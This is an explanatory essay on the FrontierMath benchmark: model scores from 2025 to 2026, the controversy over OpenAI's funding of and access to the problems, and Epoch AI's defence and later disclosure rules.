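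In October 2025 Epoch AI tested the most expensive versions of three companies' models on Tier 4. None of them had an API (a way for programs to send questions to a model) when the tests began, so staff used the companies' web apps and marked the answers by hand. In the apps, the models could search the web and run code. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems (13%), Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved five, and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy solved fewer. Epoch AI called GPT-5 Pro's score a new record but noted that its one-problem lead was not statistically significant.

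A repeat of the GPT-5 Pro test shows how much the results depend on chance. After OpenAI released an API for the model, Epoch AI ran it again on the standard scaffold. The model solved six problems in each run, but only four were the same, for a total of eight different problems. With so few problems, the same model could easily have placed first or second by chance.

Google then took the lead with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 38% on Tiers 1–3 and 19% on Tier 4 in November 2025. Epoch AI reported those scores after Google had released the model. Google left FrontierMath out of its launch table and used competition-style problems to show the model's mathematical ability.

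OpenAI responded within a month with *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025), a post of 11 December that reported a score of 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on Tiers 1–3 and called it a new state of the art. OpenAI ran the model with a Python tool and maximum reasoning effort. The model led Gemini 3 Pro by about two points, less than the three-point standard error Epoch AI reported for Gemini's score, so the result did not establish which model was better.

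GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version, made a clearer advance on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, from January 2026, reports that it solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, against the previous best of 19%. These included 11 of the 13 problems that models had already solved and four that no model had solved before. The mathematician Joel Hass, who wrote one of the four, suggested a harder version of his problem, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved that too.

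### What Epoch AI could test before a launch

Epoch AI tested most models only after their release, and often with difficulty. Its standard software kept timing out on GPT-5.2 Pro, so staff again entered the problems on the ChatGPT website. The result appeared about six weeks after OpenAI announced the model, by which time most of the press coverage was over and readers had formed their view from OpenAI's own figures.

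OpenAI gave Epoch AI access to GPT-5.4 before the release, so this time coverage of the launch could include outside test results alongside OpenAI's own claims. GPT-5.4 Pro set records of 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. Epoch AI also ran the standard version of GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, ten more times on Tier 4. Together, those ten runs solved 38% of the problems at least once, the same share that Pro solved in one run.

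A tester who depends on a developer for early access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. This does not seem to have softened the findings in Epoch AI's post, since it also reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of the problems in *Open Problems*, a separate collection of unsolved questions. But the developer still decides who gets early access and to which models, so a company that expects a poor result can withhold access until after the launch.

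Two other developers paid for tests. xAI paid for a test of Grok 4, and on its advice Epoch AI limited each of the model's replies on Tier 4 to 128,000 tokens, whereas its default was no limit. Grok 4 scored 2%, so the payment did not buy a good score. In 2026, Google DeepMind paid for a test of its AI co-mathematician, which did much better.

OpenAI also seems to have needed Epoch AI's help with its later launch figures, though it does not describe the arrangement. The 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking corresponds to 117 right answers out of 290. OpenAI had the solutions to only 237 of those problems, and no whole number of right answers out of 237 gives 40.3%. GPT-5.5's 35.4% on Tier 4 corresponds to 17 out of 48, but OpenAI had only 28 of the 48 problems. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 out of 41, and OpenAI cannot have had more than 28 of those unless Epoch AI gave it more. Averages over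 several runs could produce similar percentages by coincidence, but the simpler explanation is that Epoch AI ran or marked at least part of each test. OpenAI produced the o3 figure alone, but it may not have done so for the later scores it published.

### The record in 2026

GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 with scores of 51.7% on Tiers 1–3 and 35.4% on Tier 4. It solved one fewer Tier 4 problem than GPT-5.4 Pro, but GPT-5.5 was the standard model and GPT-5.4 Pro the expensive one, so the lower score is not evidence that OpenAI's models had got worse.

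Google DeepMind took the Tier 4 record in May with a system of AI agents rather than a single model. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a workspace in which a coordinating agent splits a research question into parts and assigns them to other agents, which search the literature, write and run code on many machines at once, or review drafts. The agents run on Google's commercially available Gemini models, with no special training. The system solved 23 of the 48 Tier 4 problems (48%), which Zheng and colleagues call the highest score of any AI system evaluated.

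Google had no copy of the private problems, so its team could not adjust the agents to them. The comparison with GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% is still uneven, because the co-mathematician has its own scaffold, which includes literature search and built-in review. The scaffold and the computation it uses presumably account for some of the five extra problems solved. The result is better evidence of what a company can build around a model than of whether Gemini was better at mathematics than GPT-5.4.

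In June Epoch AI replaced v1 with the corrected v2. According to 量子位, OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models, which led to the audit. The Decoder reported from Epoch AI's results that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on v2, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. On Tier 4, Claude Fable 5 was 13 points, or about five problems, ahead of GPT-5.5 under the same test conditions.

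Later sources differ slightly on Fable 5's score. OpenAI reports 87.8%, or 36 of 41 problems, which matches Epoch AI's rounded figure. 量子位 reports 90.2%, which would be 37 of 41. The higher score may come from a different run.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 83.0%, about 34 of 41 problems and still behind Fable 5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%. On 3 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6%. All three figures appear in the results table on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. According to a footnote, each score is the model's highest at any effort setting. Choosing the highest score favors lucky runs, so it can raise a result slightly, perhaps by about one problem on a set of 41. This could not account for Astra's four-problem lead over Fable 5, and the same rule applies to the other models in the table.

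### Which developers quoted the test, and where they put it

In December 2024, the FrontierMath score was one of the main results OpenAI presented for o3. On the launch pages for 2025 models, it was one result among many. OpenAI gave the test more weight again in its GPT-5.2 post, writing that gains on benchmarks like FrontierMath reflect "stronger general reasoning and abstraction" that carries over into coding, data analysis and experimental design. This claim makes the score relevant to customers who will never need pure mathematics, but OpenAI gave no measurements of the transfer alongside it.

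FrontierMath was less prominent at the next launches. OpenAI listed GPT-5.5's two scores in a table. When it introduced GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it put coding, office work, cybersecurity and science first and described GPT-5.6 Sol as its best coding model yet. OpenAI had no mathematics record to announce that month because Fable 5 was still ahead.

With Astra, FrontierMath moved to the second paragraph of the launch page, after a one-sentence introduction. OpenAI writes there that Astra "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score", the first test result on the page, ahead of ARC-AGI-3 and the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. The page also quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch AI: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, the announcement on OpenAI's forum, starts with three tests of computer work, followed by Tier 4, which again comes before ARC-AGI-3.

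The press repeated the FrontierMath score. The day after the launch, The Next Web (2026) compared Astra's 97.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0%, although it put the ARC-AGI-3 result first and noted that talk of human-level AI had drawn most of the attention.

Mathematics was a natural headline for OpenAI because Astra had a clear lead there, while the same table included less flattering results. Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. It also trailed Fable 5.1 on an index of general ability from the research firm Artificial Analysis. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability, which combines many benchmarks. On the matching index for software engineering, Astra scored 164, against 167 for Fable 5.1.

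OpenAI also changed which part of the test it quoted. The December 2025 post gave only the score on Tiers 1–3, while the Astra page gives only the score on Tier 4, where a result near 100% is more impressive. Both numbers are fair, but a reader who followed only OpenAI's headlines would see scores of 25% and then 40% on one set of problems, followed by 98% on another set with a corrected answer key.

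Other developers usually let Epoch AI announce their scores. Google had good reason not to mention FrontierMath when it launched Gemini 3 Pro, because Epoch AI tested the model only after its release and Google, unlike OpenAI, could not run the private problems itself. In May 2026, when Google had an outside result in time for publication, it put the score in the abstract of its co-mathematician paper. Its earlier silence was therefore probably due to a lack of access rather than doubts about the test.

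For a long time, Anthropic had little to gain from comparing its models with others on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a dated list of its work on the subject, includes a May 2026 finding that Claude models did better at software engineering than their general ability would predict, and worse at mathematics. The gap in mathematics had narrowed in the newest models. When Fable 5 took the lead a month later, the scores that circulated were Epoch AI's, and OpenAI later published them as the scores to beat.

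Over the whole period, companies were most likely to feature a FrontierMath result prominently when it set a record, as they are with most benchmarks. OpenAI had its own copy of most of the problems, so it could also check before a launch whether it had a record.

### When Tier 4 reached saturation

OpenAI called Tier 4 saturated on 3 September 2026, because Astra had missed only one of the 41 private problems. Epoch AI had reached the same verdict by 12 September, because Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. 量子位 explained that day that Epoch AI counts a problem as solved once any model has answered it correctly in any run. The two counts can differ because Astra does not solve the same problems in every run, and it can miss a problem that another model has solved.

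Tier 4 also became saturated in September in the ordinary sense, meaning that it stopped separating the best models. It still separated them over the summer, when Claude Opus 5 solved 30 of the 41 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol about 34 and Fable 5 about 36. After Astra solved 40, a better model could gain only one more, though the tier can still rank weaker systems.

The last Tier 4 problem to be solved came from Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University. Models had already solved two of his other problems, and he had said that both solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. He said the AI's solution to this one was close to his own. Epoch AI had written on its page of sample problems that some of Tier 4 might remain unsolved for decades, but models solved all of it in 14 months.

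On 1 September, two days before the Astra launch, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a successor benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In the first tests by Adamczewski and Bloom, Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's launch table for Astra doesn't include the new benchmark.

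FrontierMath was also missing from the main pitch for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that followed in the autumn. OpenAI says Sol approaches Astra's performance on a selection of tests. Online Tech Tips' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.1 Sol shows dramatic improvements in legacy code migration including COBOL* (2026) covers the announcement, and the tests it names measure coding, computer use and professional work.

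## The critics' case: a hard test gives developers something to optimize

In January 2025, a participant in the LessWrong discussion under meemi's complaint asked for an explanation of what harm OpenAI's access to FrontierMath could do. The participant wrote that OpenAI already had a vast supply of hard problems to train on, and that if it had faked o3's score, that would slow AI progress rather than speed it up.

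The participant had a point about faking. Contamination raises a model's score without making the model much better, so it does little to bring strong AI closer. The economist Romer was complaining about an unfair measurement, not about acceleration. The critics who feared acceleration were thinking of tuning, which really does improve models, so they had more reason to worry about an honest developer than about one that cheats.

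### Why a good test is harder to get than good problems

A commenter, plex, replied that very hard, high-quality benchmarks are "much more scarce and important for capabilities advancing than just training data". The comment gives no further argument, but the way Epoch AI built FrontierMath makes the claim plausible. Test problems have to meet much stricter rules than training problems, which can be old, can have solutions all over the web, and can include a few wrong answers among millions without much damage. Even with expert authors and reviewers, Epoch AI let many errors through.

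Tests also stop being useful to developers once models saturate them. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong post about the affair, described machine-learning research as trying many things and seeing what works, which requires a test that can separate good ideas from bad ones. By late 2024, the standard mathematics tests were too saturated to do that.

People on the other side of the dispute agreed that such tests are valuable. Besiroglu wrote that AI labs benefit greatly from test sets their models have never seen, and Nat McAleese of OpenAI called hard, uncontaminated benchmarks "incredibly valuable". Meemi asked where the value came from, if not from guiding development. Publicity was one possibility, but a good score would be about as useful for that if someone else owned the problems. Meemi therefore expected OpenAI to use the set for future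 models, and challenged readers to name incredibly valuable uses that did not guide development. At least one possible use is to measure what a finished model can do before deciding how to release it. But a company would not need to own the problems for that, since an outside tester with early access could supply the same information.

The main problem with the scarcity argument is that OpenAI could have built a similar test itself. According to *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, the mathematicians received roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem. Another LessWrong user estimated from what seemed to be Epoch AI's job advertisements that the whole project cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which is very little for OpenAI. One advertisement offered a project lead a contract of about seven months.

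A commenter on the same post raised this objection, asking how much longer it would have taken OpenAI to set aside some of its own training problems as a test or hire mathematicians directly. Someone replied that problems taken from the training data would probably work less well, but conceded that hiring mathematicians would not have taken much longer, assuming they were as willing to work for OpenAI as for Epoch AI. If that is right, the commission probably saved OpenAI some months and some trouble with recruitment, but it did not give the company anything it could not have obtained another way.

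### Testing ten variants instead of one finished model

Somebody in meemi's thread asked whether the funding made any difference, since Epoch AI would presumably have tested OpenAI's models anyway. The reply was that OpenAI could run the problems whenever it liked, including on many small models with slightly different designs and on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Those scores help a developer make more progress, and make it faster, whereas a score on the final model measures the progress already made.

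An invented example shows the difference. A team has ten variants of a training method but can build a full-size model with only one. Nine would produce a model that solves 20% of hard mathematics problems, and the tenth would produce one that solves 30%. All ten score about 95% on the older tests, so the team has to guess which is best. It builds its model, sends it to an outside tester and most likely hears that it scored about 20%. The team then knows how well its model performs, but not that another variant would have reached 30%.

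Now suppose that the team owns a hard test with 250 problems and an answer key, and that small versions of the ten variants score the same as the full-size models would. When the team tests all ten, the nine ordinary variants get about 50 problems right, give or take six or so, and the best one gets about 75. If luck affects each variant independently, the best one gets the highest score about 97% of the time.

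| What the team uses to choose (invented figures) | Chance of choosing the best variant | Average score of the chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| Old tests only, with outside grading afterwards | 10% | 21% |
| A weaker hard test of its own, which finds the best variant half the time | 50% | 25% |
| A private copy of the 250-problem test | about 97% | about 30% |

The team can repeat this with every new batch of ideas, keeping the changes that raise the score. Researchers call this hill climbing. An outside test after each release is much too slow for it.

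The table also shows why it matters how easily a developer can build a substitute. The owner of the 250 problems gains about nine points against a team with no hard test, but about five against a team with a mediocre test of its own. A developer as rich as OpenAI surely had some hard mathematics problems of its own, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to the advantage the critics had in mind.

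The size of the benefit also depends on how far apart the variants are and how many problems they can solve. If the best variant were only two points better than the rest, developers using the 250 problems would identify it less than a third of the time. The test is also of little use when every model fails nearly all of it. If nine variants solved 1% of the problems and the best one solved 2%, the best would average five right answers against two or three for the others, and luck would hide the difference about half the time. The leading models of 2024 scored about this low on FrontierMath, and small experimental models would presumably have done worse. The test became more useful for comparing variants once small reasoning models such as o4-mini could solve a fair share of it.

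Despite its faulty problems, the test would still have helped a team choose between model variants. The team only needs to know which variant is better, and correcting the problems hardly changed how models ranked.

The critics disagreed about how much evaluation on demand would help developers. One participant in meemi's thread claimed, without offering evidence, that tests on small models account for the vast majority of capability gains. The commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* was more cautious, and thought OpenAI was unlikely to have trained on the problems but wrote that being able to run them at any time would make hill climbing "a bit easier". The commenter saw nothing wrong with a private benchmark that Epoch AI applied only to new releases, so the objection was to the terms of OpenAI's access and not to FrontierMath's existence.

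Jason Rute (2025), writing in the Lean proof language community's online chat, thought people were being much too hard on Epoch AI, although he agreed that it had made a huge mistake. Until recently, he wrote, benchmarks were public and anyone could train on them. Developers employ people to remove the standard test questions from training data, but he was not sure that they catch everything. His comparison weakens the critics' case, because every developer can run a public benchmark on every checkpoint. If evaluation on demand speeds up AI, the older tests did so too. The critics' best answer is that by 2024 the older tests had become too easy to guide anyone, while FrontierMath seemed to have years of room left.

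A user called ozziegooen pointed out in meemi's thread that OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on the problems did not rule out this kind of use. Another participant told Epoch AI that if OpenAI had also agreed not to use the problems this way, Epoch AI should say so in writing, and perhaps explain why OpenAI had received privileged access to data it could not use for the obvious purpose.

### Written solutions as a check on reasoning

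The mathematicians' solutions could also be useful for process reward models, which *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* discusses. These are AI models that grade each step of another model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. A developer can use the grades to reward good steps in training. It can also use them when the model answers a question. The model proposes several next steps, the grader scores each one, and the model continues from the one with the best score.

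Such a grader is hard to build for difficult mathematics, because someone has to check its grades. Suppose a model's argument has twelve steps and goes wrong at the seventh. The final answer shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. An expert's written solution can help a developer find the bad step and see whether the grader caught it. The developer could do this without training anything on the FrontierMath solutions, so OpenAI's promise, read literally, would allow it.

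The post presents this as a possibility and says it is not claiming that OpenAI did it. Nobody outside the company knew how o3 worked, and the author guessed from other developers' publications that it used a grader of this kind. The idea also has a practical weakness, because a model can reach the right answer by a route the mathematician never considered, and its steps then won't match the written solution even though they are correct. Errors in the set would do more harm here than in a comparison of variants, since a developer that trusted a wrong solution would penalize a grader for being right.

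### The attraction of a record

In *FrontierMath: Another dangerous tool to advanced AI*, a post updated in November 2025, the mathematician J. Polak calls the creation of the test extremely dangerous because it gives AI developers an "attractive benchmark" and will motivate them to make their systems more capable. This objection does not depend on OpenAI's access to the test.

Polak's views are far more radical than those of the LessWrong critics. Polak wants governments or universities to end all machine-learning programs, commercial AI development to be banned, and existing code to be permanently deleted. Polak thinks there is nothing left to learn by measuring AI, because it is already clear that AI is dangerous and has no net benefit. Polak also argues that careful study helps companies make AI just safe enough for the public to accept, and that the problems will encourage regulation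 that suits large corporations. In Polak's opinion, the mathematicians who took part showed a complete lack of wisdom.

Someone who rejects all of that can still accept the point about motivation. Plex made a similar point alongside more moderate claims, writing that the benchmark gave OpenAI "an unusually important number-goes-up to optimize for". But Polak offers no evidence that any company moved people or computing power into mathematics because of the test. AI companies had other reasons to work on mathematics, including the ease of checking answers by computer, and other records to pursue.

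The two arguments also call for different remedies. Epoch AI could have met the objection to private testing by refusing to hand over the problems. It could have satisfied Polak only by not building FrontierMath, or at least by not publishing any scores.

### Contributors who wanted to reduce risk

Some of the anger in January 2025 was about dishonesty and did not depend on whether FrontierMath had sped up AI. One participant in meemi's thread objected that Epoch AI had concealed OpenAI's funding and access to the solutions, and that some people would not have worked on the project had they known. The funding and access themselves did not bother this person. Another participant wrote that misleading people about a benchmark is a problem simply because it is dishonest.

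Plex combined the two complaints into a stronger charge, a betrayal of trust. Plex thought some contributors had probably hoped to reduce existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. They believed they were helping to build clear warning signs that would show the world when AI reached a dangerous level. Plex argued that their work would instead bring dangerous systems closer by giving OpenAI a target. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* is gentler. It warns safety researchers that "building a shield can indirectly help people build a better sword", and says that OpenAI may have "inadvertently" paid people to advance AI against their wishes.

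This charge holds only if some contributors wanted to reduce AI risk, Epoch AI led them to think the project would do so, and the project actually increased the risk. The second claim is the weakest. When a commenter asked why anyone considered FrontierMath a safety project, the reply was that Epoch AI had presented it as a test of the limits of AI in mathematics, but that a number of contributors cared about safety and would have refused to take part if they had known about OpenAI's exclusive access. Plex relied more on Epoch AI's reputation, describing it as an "apparently x-risk focused org" that had implied the test was for evaluating danger. A contributor could easily have formed that impression without Epoch AI saying so.

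The mathematician Lionel Levine had safety in mind when he contributed to FrontierMath, but he wrote that it was clear from the beginning, reading between the lines, that the project had an industry sponsor and that OpenAI was an obvious guess. He thought the balance between safety and capabilities was less favorable than in his other research, and he drafted an email to withdraw but never sent it. Looking back, he thought staying was the right decision because he had learned from working on something with a direct impact, "even if the sign of the impact is ambiguous". His first lesson was that benchmarks have a very large impact.

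Levine's account supports part of each complaint. He considered leaving because of the risk of helping AI companies, and he came to think that benchmarks matter a great deal. But he could make his own decision only because he had guessed what Epoch AI had not told him, and contributors who took the secrecy rules at face value did not have that chance.

Meemi also complained about pay. Many people will accept less money from a nonprofit than from OpenAI, so some contributors may have unknowingly given a rich company a discount. Meemi considered this fairly minor, but it is relevant to whether OpenAI could have hired the same mathematicians itself, since some would have asked for more money and others would have refused.

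Epoch AI later promised to disclose such arrangements, which lets people who distrust AI companies decline to contribute. Disclosure does nothing to limit acceleration, because a benchmark would guide a developer's research just as well if all its authors knew the sponsor and agreed to the terms.

### Was informing the world worth it?

In the most direct exchange about harms and benefits in meemi's thread, a participant who had been explaining the critics' concerns thought FrontierMath was still good on balance. A critic guessed the reasoning was that a better understanding of what is coming is valuable enough to make "burning some runway", or giving up some of the time left to prepare, acceptable. The critic could imagine that argument being right but gave it a probability of less than 15%.

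The defender replied that this was basically right, and that the benefits of informing the world probably outweighed the harm from acceleration, though they could imagine changing their mind fairly easily. This judgment drew on a distinction that people who work on AI risk make between timelines, meaning how soon very powerful AI arrives, and takeoff speed, meaning how quickly it then goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff gives governments and researchers time to react. The defender thought takeoff speed mattered more and could not tell how FrontierMath would affect it.

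The critic agreed that takeoff speed mattered more than timelines but expected the benchmark to affect it much less. The critic did not think the public information the benchmark provided was worth the loss of time, partly because Epoch AI was supplying it. In the critic's view, Epoch AI avoided talking about AI risk in public and its leaders did not focus on the danger of AI systems taking control, so a chart of rising mathematics scores would reach people without the explanation they needed to act on it.

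Neither side estimated how much sooner FrontierMath would bring powerful AI. Even a modest gain in public understanding would justify a day's acceleration, but to justify six months, the public would have to learn a great deal and act on it. The defender counted a better-informed world as a benefit in itself, while the critic counted only information that would lead people to reduce the risk.

The defender's argument supports FrontierMath more strongly than it supports OpenAI's access to it. Epoch AI could have informed the public by testing released models itself and keeping all the problems. The commenter who had asked how much longer OpenAI would have needed to build its own test replied that this might not have been enough, because Epoch AI may not have had the means to get the best performance out of the strongest models. The commenter estimated that OpenAI's o3 runs on ARC-AGI cost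 roughly $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI but two or three researchers' salaries at Epoch AI. If the aim is to forecast AI progress, it makes sense to want developers to run the test with their own money and report the results.

That is a reason to let OpenAI run the test in late 2024, but not necessarily to let it keep the problems and run them without limit. Epoch AI could have asked for a fixed number of runs on finished models, with a written record of each. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* proposes a similar safeguard, a written agreement on whether a developer may use the data for training, for checking its methods during development, or only for evaluating its models.

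## Epoch AI's answer: public understanding comes first

Epoch AI concedes part of what its critics say. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), director Jaime Sevilla wrote that many of the organization's projects "may help advance the state of the art in artificial intelligence". His first example was the mathematics benchmark it built with OpenAI. He also named its research on scaling laws (formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power) and on the bottlenecks that might stop developers from building larger models.

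Sevilla denied that any of this was meant to advance AI. He wrote that Epoch AI picks projects that help society understand where AI is heading, and that as an organization it is "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will be good for the world. In November 2026, the FAQ on Epoch AI's funding page still included the same concession and statement of neutrality, in nearly the same words.

### The argument in steps

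Sevilla wrote an introduction to his organization, not a formal defense of FrontierMath, but his post contains the parts of one:

1. People make better decisions about AI, on average, when they know more about it.
2. Most information about AI would otherwise stay with the few people who work closely on it.
3. A very hard mathematics test would show how far AI can solve new and difficult reasoning problems.
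4. Epoch AI may take on projects that speed up AI, or slow it down, as long as their primary purpose is public understanding.
5. Epoch AI was therefore right to build FrontierMath, even if the benchmark sped up AI.

This argument is compatible with acceleration. The four premises could all be true even if OpenAI used its copy of the problems to choose between model variants, as the critics feared. Epoch AI claims that acceleration should not decide whether it takes on a project, so a critic has to dispute one of the premises.

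The first premise is modest because it is only about averages, and Sevilla expects to disagree with some of the decisions that his organization's work informs. But he lists AI developers among the intended readers, along with journalists and policy experts, and a developer with better information will often use it to build stronger AI. A supporter of Epoch AI gives an example in Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*. The supporter describes Epoch AI's purpose as keeping key decision-makers well informed, and is encouraged that Satya Nadella has used its graphs in a slide deck. Nadella runs Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors.

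In his post, Sevilla supports the third premise by writing that FrontierMath "has become a popular measure of AI capabilities", and he concludes that the bet paid off. Popularity shows that people quote the test, which is not quite the same as understanding AI better. The mathematician Polak feared this popularity.

Sevilla makes a more damaging admission about the contract, writing that OpenAI's position as the only AI company with access has "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". OpenAI quoted the benchmark more than anyone else, so the contract weakened trust in the scores the public heard most often. That counts against the deal by Epoch AI's own standard, even for someone who doesn't mind acceleration.

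### How much work neutrality does

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is the weakest of the four. That premise concerns only a project's purpose, not the size of its side effects. Two benchmarks could teach the public equally much, while one brought powerful AI a week closer and the other brought it two years closer. If public understanding were the primary purpose of both, the rule as Sevilla states it would permit both and give no reason to prefer the first. Epoch AI would probably hesitate over the second, but it would then be considering acceleration, which the rule leaves out.

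The stated reason for neutrality is that Epoch AI's staff, like the wider AI community, disagree about whether advancing AI will benefit society. Even if both sides are equally likely to be right, their views cancel out only if the good one side expects is about as large as the harm the other expects. Suppose half the staff think a year's acceleration would do a little good, and the other half think it would do ten times as much harm. Anyone who gives both views equal credence then has a strong reason to avoid acceleration. If the sizes were reversed, that person would have a strong reason to welcome it.

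Sevilla may just mean that Epoch AI as an institution takes no side. A national statistics office publishes unemployment figures without considering whether they will help the government or the opposition, and most people think this is right. The comparison fits Epoch AI's public data, which anyone can use, better than it fits the FrontierMath contract. A statistics office that gave one party the figures early, on exclusive terms, would no longer look neutral, whatever its staff believed.

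### What a critic would have to show

Proving that FrontierMath accelerated AI is therefore not enough to refute Epoch AI. The most ambitious way to refute it is to show that the acceleration did more harm than the public's new knowledge did good. That requires estimating both effects and deciding whether faster AI progress is good or bad, a question on which Epoch AI declines to take a position. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will count its earlier arrival as a benefit, so stronger evidence of acceleration will make them approve of the benchmark more.

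A critic could also argue that people learned little from the scores, or nothing that changed a decision. If so, even slight harm would outweigh the benefit.

The most promising objection is that Epoch AI could have kept the problems to itself and taught the public just as much with less acceleration. A critic needs to assume only that acceleration does some harm, not how much. Epoch AI's best reply is that it needed OpenAI's money. Schmidt Sciences later paid for the *Open Problems* pilot and got no ownership in return, so philanthropic money for such work exists. But that funding came after FrontierMath had become well known and paid for a much smaller set of problems, so it is weak evidence of what Epoch AI could have raised in 2024.

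### Sevilla's own opinions

In January 2025 Sevilla himself called slowing down AI development a mistake, and a few months later he wrote that, on balance, he supports faster development because people would benefit sooner. He said it could matter a great deal to his older relatives whether rapid growth driven by AI came in ten years or in twenty. He would not endanger his family and everyone else now alive for a small reduction in the chance of a terrible long-term outcome, and he thought it unfair to ask that of him. He added that such a decision should not be his alone.

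He also gave a 15% chance that AI turns out badly for humans overall. He worried less about a violent takeover by AI systems than about power concentrating in a few hands or humans gradually losing control over their own affairs.

People concerned about existential risk disagreed about what this meant. One critic took it as a plain statement that the risk hardly mattered to Sevilla compared with other things, and inferred that the risk had little influence on Epoch AI's strategy. A defender replied that a person can care about two things and still refuse to give up a lot of one for a little of the other, and added that a well-informed public generally reduces risk. Another participant suggested that Sevilla had no detailed theory of how his work would help, and just thought it was good for people to know more about something so important.

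The critic has a point about the order of Sevilla's priorities, but Sevilla does see some cause for worry, since he puts the chance of a bad outcome at 15%. Even his defender was less sure about FrontierMath than about Epoch AI's other work, though the defender added that Sevilla had not been very involved in FrontierMath. If so, his opinions explain little about why Epoch AI built the benchmark. They matter more for how it chooses projects now, because a director who expects faster AI to do good has little reason to look for ways a project might speed AI up.

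Sevilla answered some of the criticism, saying that his views were not those of his staff or the organization. He said he had helped start Epoch AI to learn more about AI risk, and had become more skeptical of it as he learned. He tries to make Epoch AI's work useful to people who disagree with him, and cited *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts that rely heavily on its research although he doesn't share their outlook.

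The argument intensified in the spring of 2025, when Besiroglu and three other employees left to found Mechanize, a start-up that makes data for training AI to do people's jobs. Some critics had thought of Epoch AI as a safety organization and felt that money meant for safety had trained people who would now speed up AI. One reader of Sevilla's June post used the departures to dispute his first premise, writing that Epoch AI's staff should be far better informed than the average reader, yet several of them had just made an incredibly bad decision. This objection only works if founding Mechanize was a bad decision, which its founders would deny. Still, two people can agree on the facts and want opposite things, so better information will not necessarily produce the decisions that either of them hopes for.

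Sevilla, by contrast, saw the same events as a sign that Epoch AI has room for very different beliefs. He cited the venture together with Apollo Research, an AI safety organization that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start.

Epoch AI also has a small financial stake in the question. According to its funding page, it invests part of its money in semiconductor and AI companies within a diversified portfolio, reasoning that any gains will come when its work matters most. It doesn't disclose the amount. These holdings mean Epoch benefits when AI companies do well, which is a little awkward for an organization that says it is neutral. Donations matter far more to its budget, though, with Coefficient Giving alone giving $22.7 million in October 2026.

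### New rules for later benchmarks

Sevilla conceded more about the terms of the OpenAI contract than about the decision to build the benchmark. He wrote that Epoch AI had told FrontierMath contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they explicitly asked. He promised three changes for future benchmarks. Epoch AI would keep ownership of them. It would give AI companies equal access, for example by publishing the benchmark or letting any company use it for a fee. It would also tell every contributor who is paying, and name the funders publicly when it releases the benchmark.

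The promises did not cover Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which came out a month later. Sevilla wrote that OpenAI would be the only AI company with access to that tier too. By November 2026, Epoch AI had added a question to its 2025 list for choosing partners: whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

Epoch AI has since released two mathematics benchmarks on which the promises can be checked.

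| | FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 | Open Problems | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|
| First released | November 2024 (Tier 4: July 2025) | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Who paid | OpenAI | Schmidt Sciences, then also verifier sales | No sponsor listed |
| Who owns or controls it | OpenAI owns the first 300 problems | Epoch AI | Epoch AI, with all code public |
| Who can read the problems | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most of them | Everyone | Everyone |
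| Who can check answers | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most problems | Epoch AI and any buyer (so far only OpenAI) | Everyone |
| Solutions known at release | All | None | None |

Epoch AI's record on ownership and disclosure is good. It names Schmidt Sciences at the top of its page for *Open Problems* and, further down, identifies OpenAI as a buyer of the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions. Its funding page has no entry for the Erdős benchmark, so general donations presumably paid for it. The benchmark may instead have had a smaller sponsor, since Epoch AI lists only donations of $70,000 or more and may omit paid engagements under $30,000. Outsiders can't easily check whether Epoch AI told every contributor about the funding in advance.

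### Open Problems: equal terms, one customer

By July 2026 AI systems had already produced significant mathematics on their own, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls those results an existence proof. They didn't show how often AI succeeds, because companies announce their successes and rarely their failures. Epoch AI wanted *Open Problems* to show this with a fixed list of problems, which supplies what it calls a "denominator", the total number of problems against which successes are counted.

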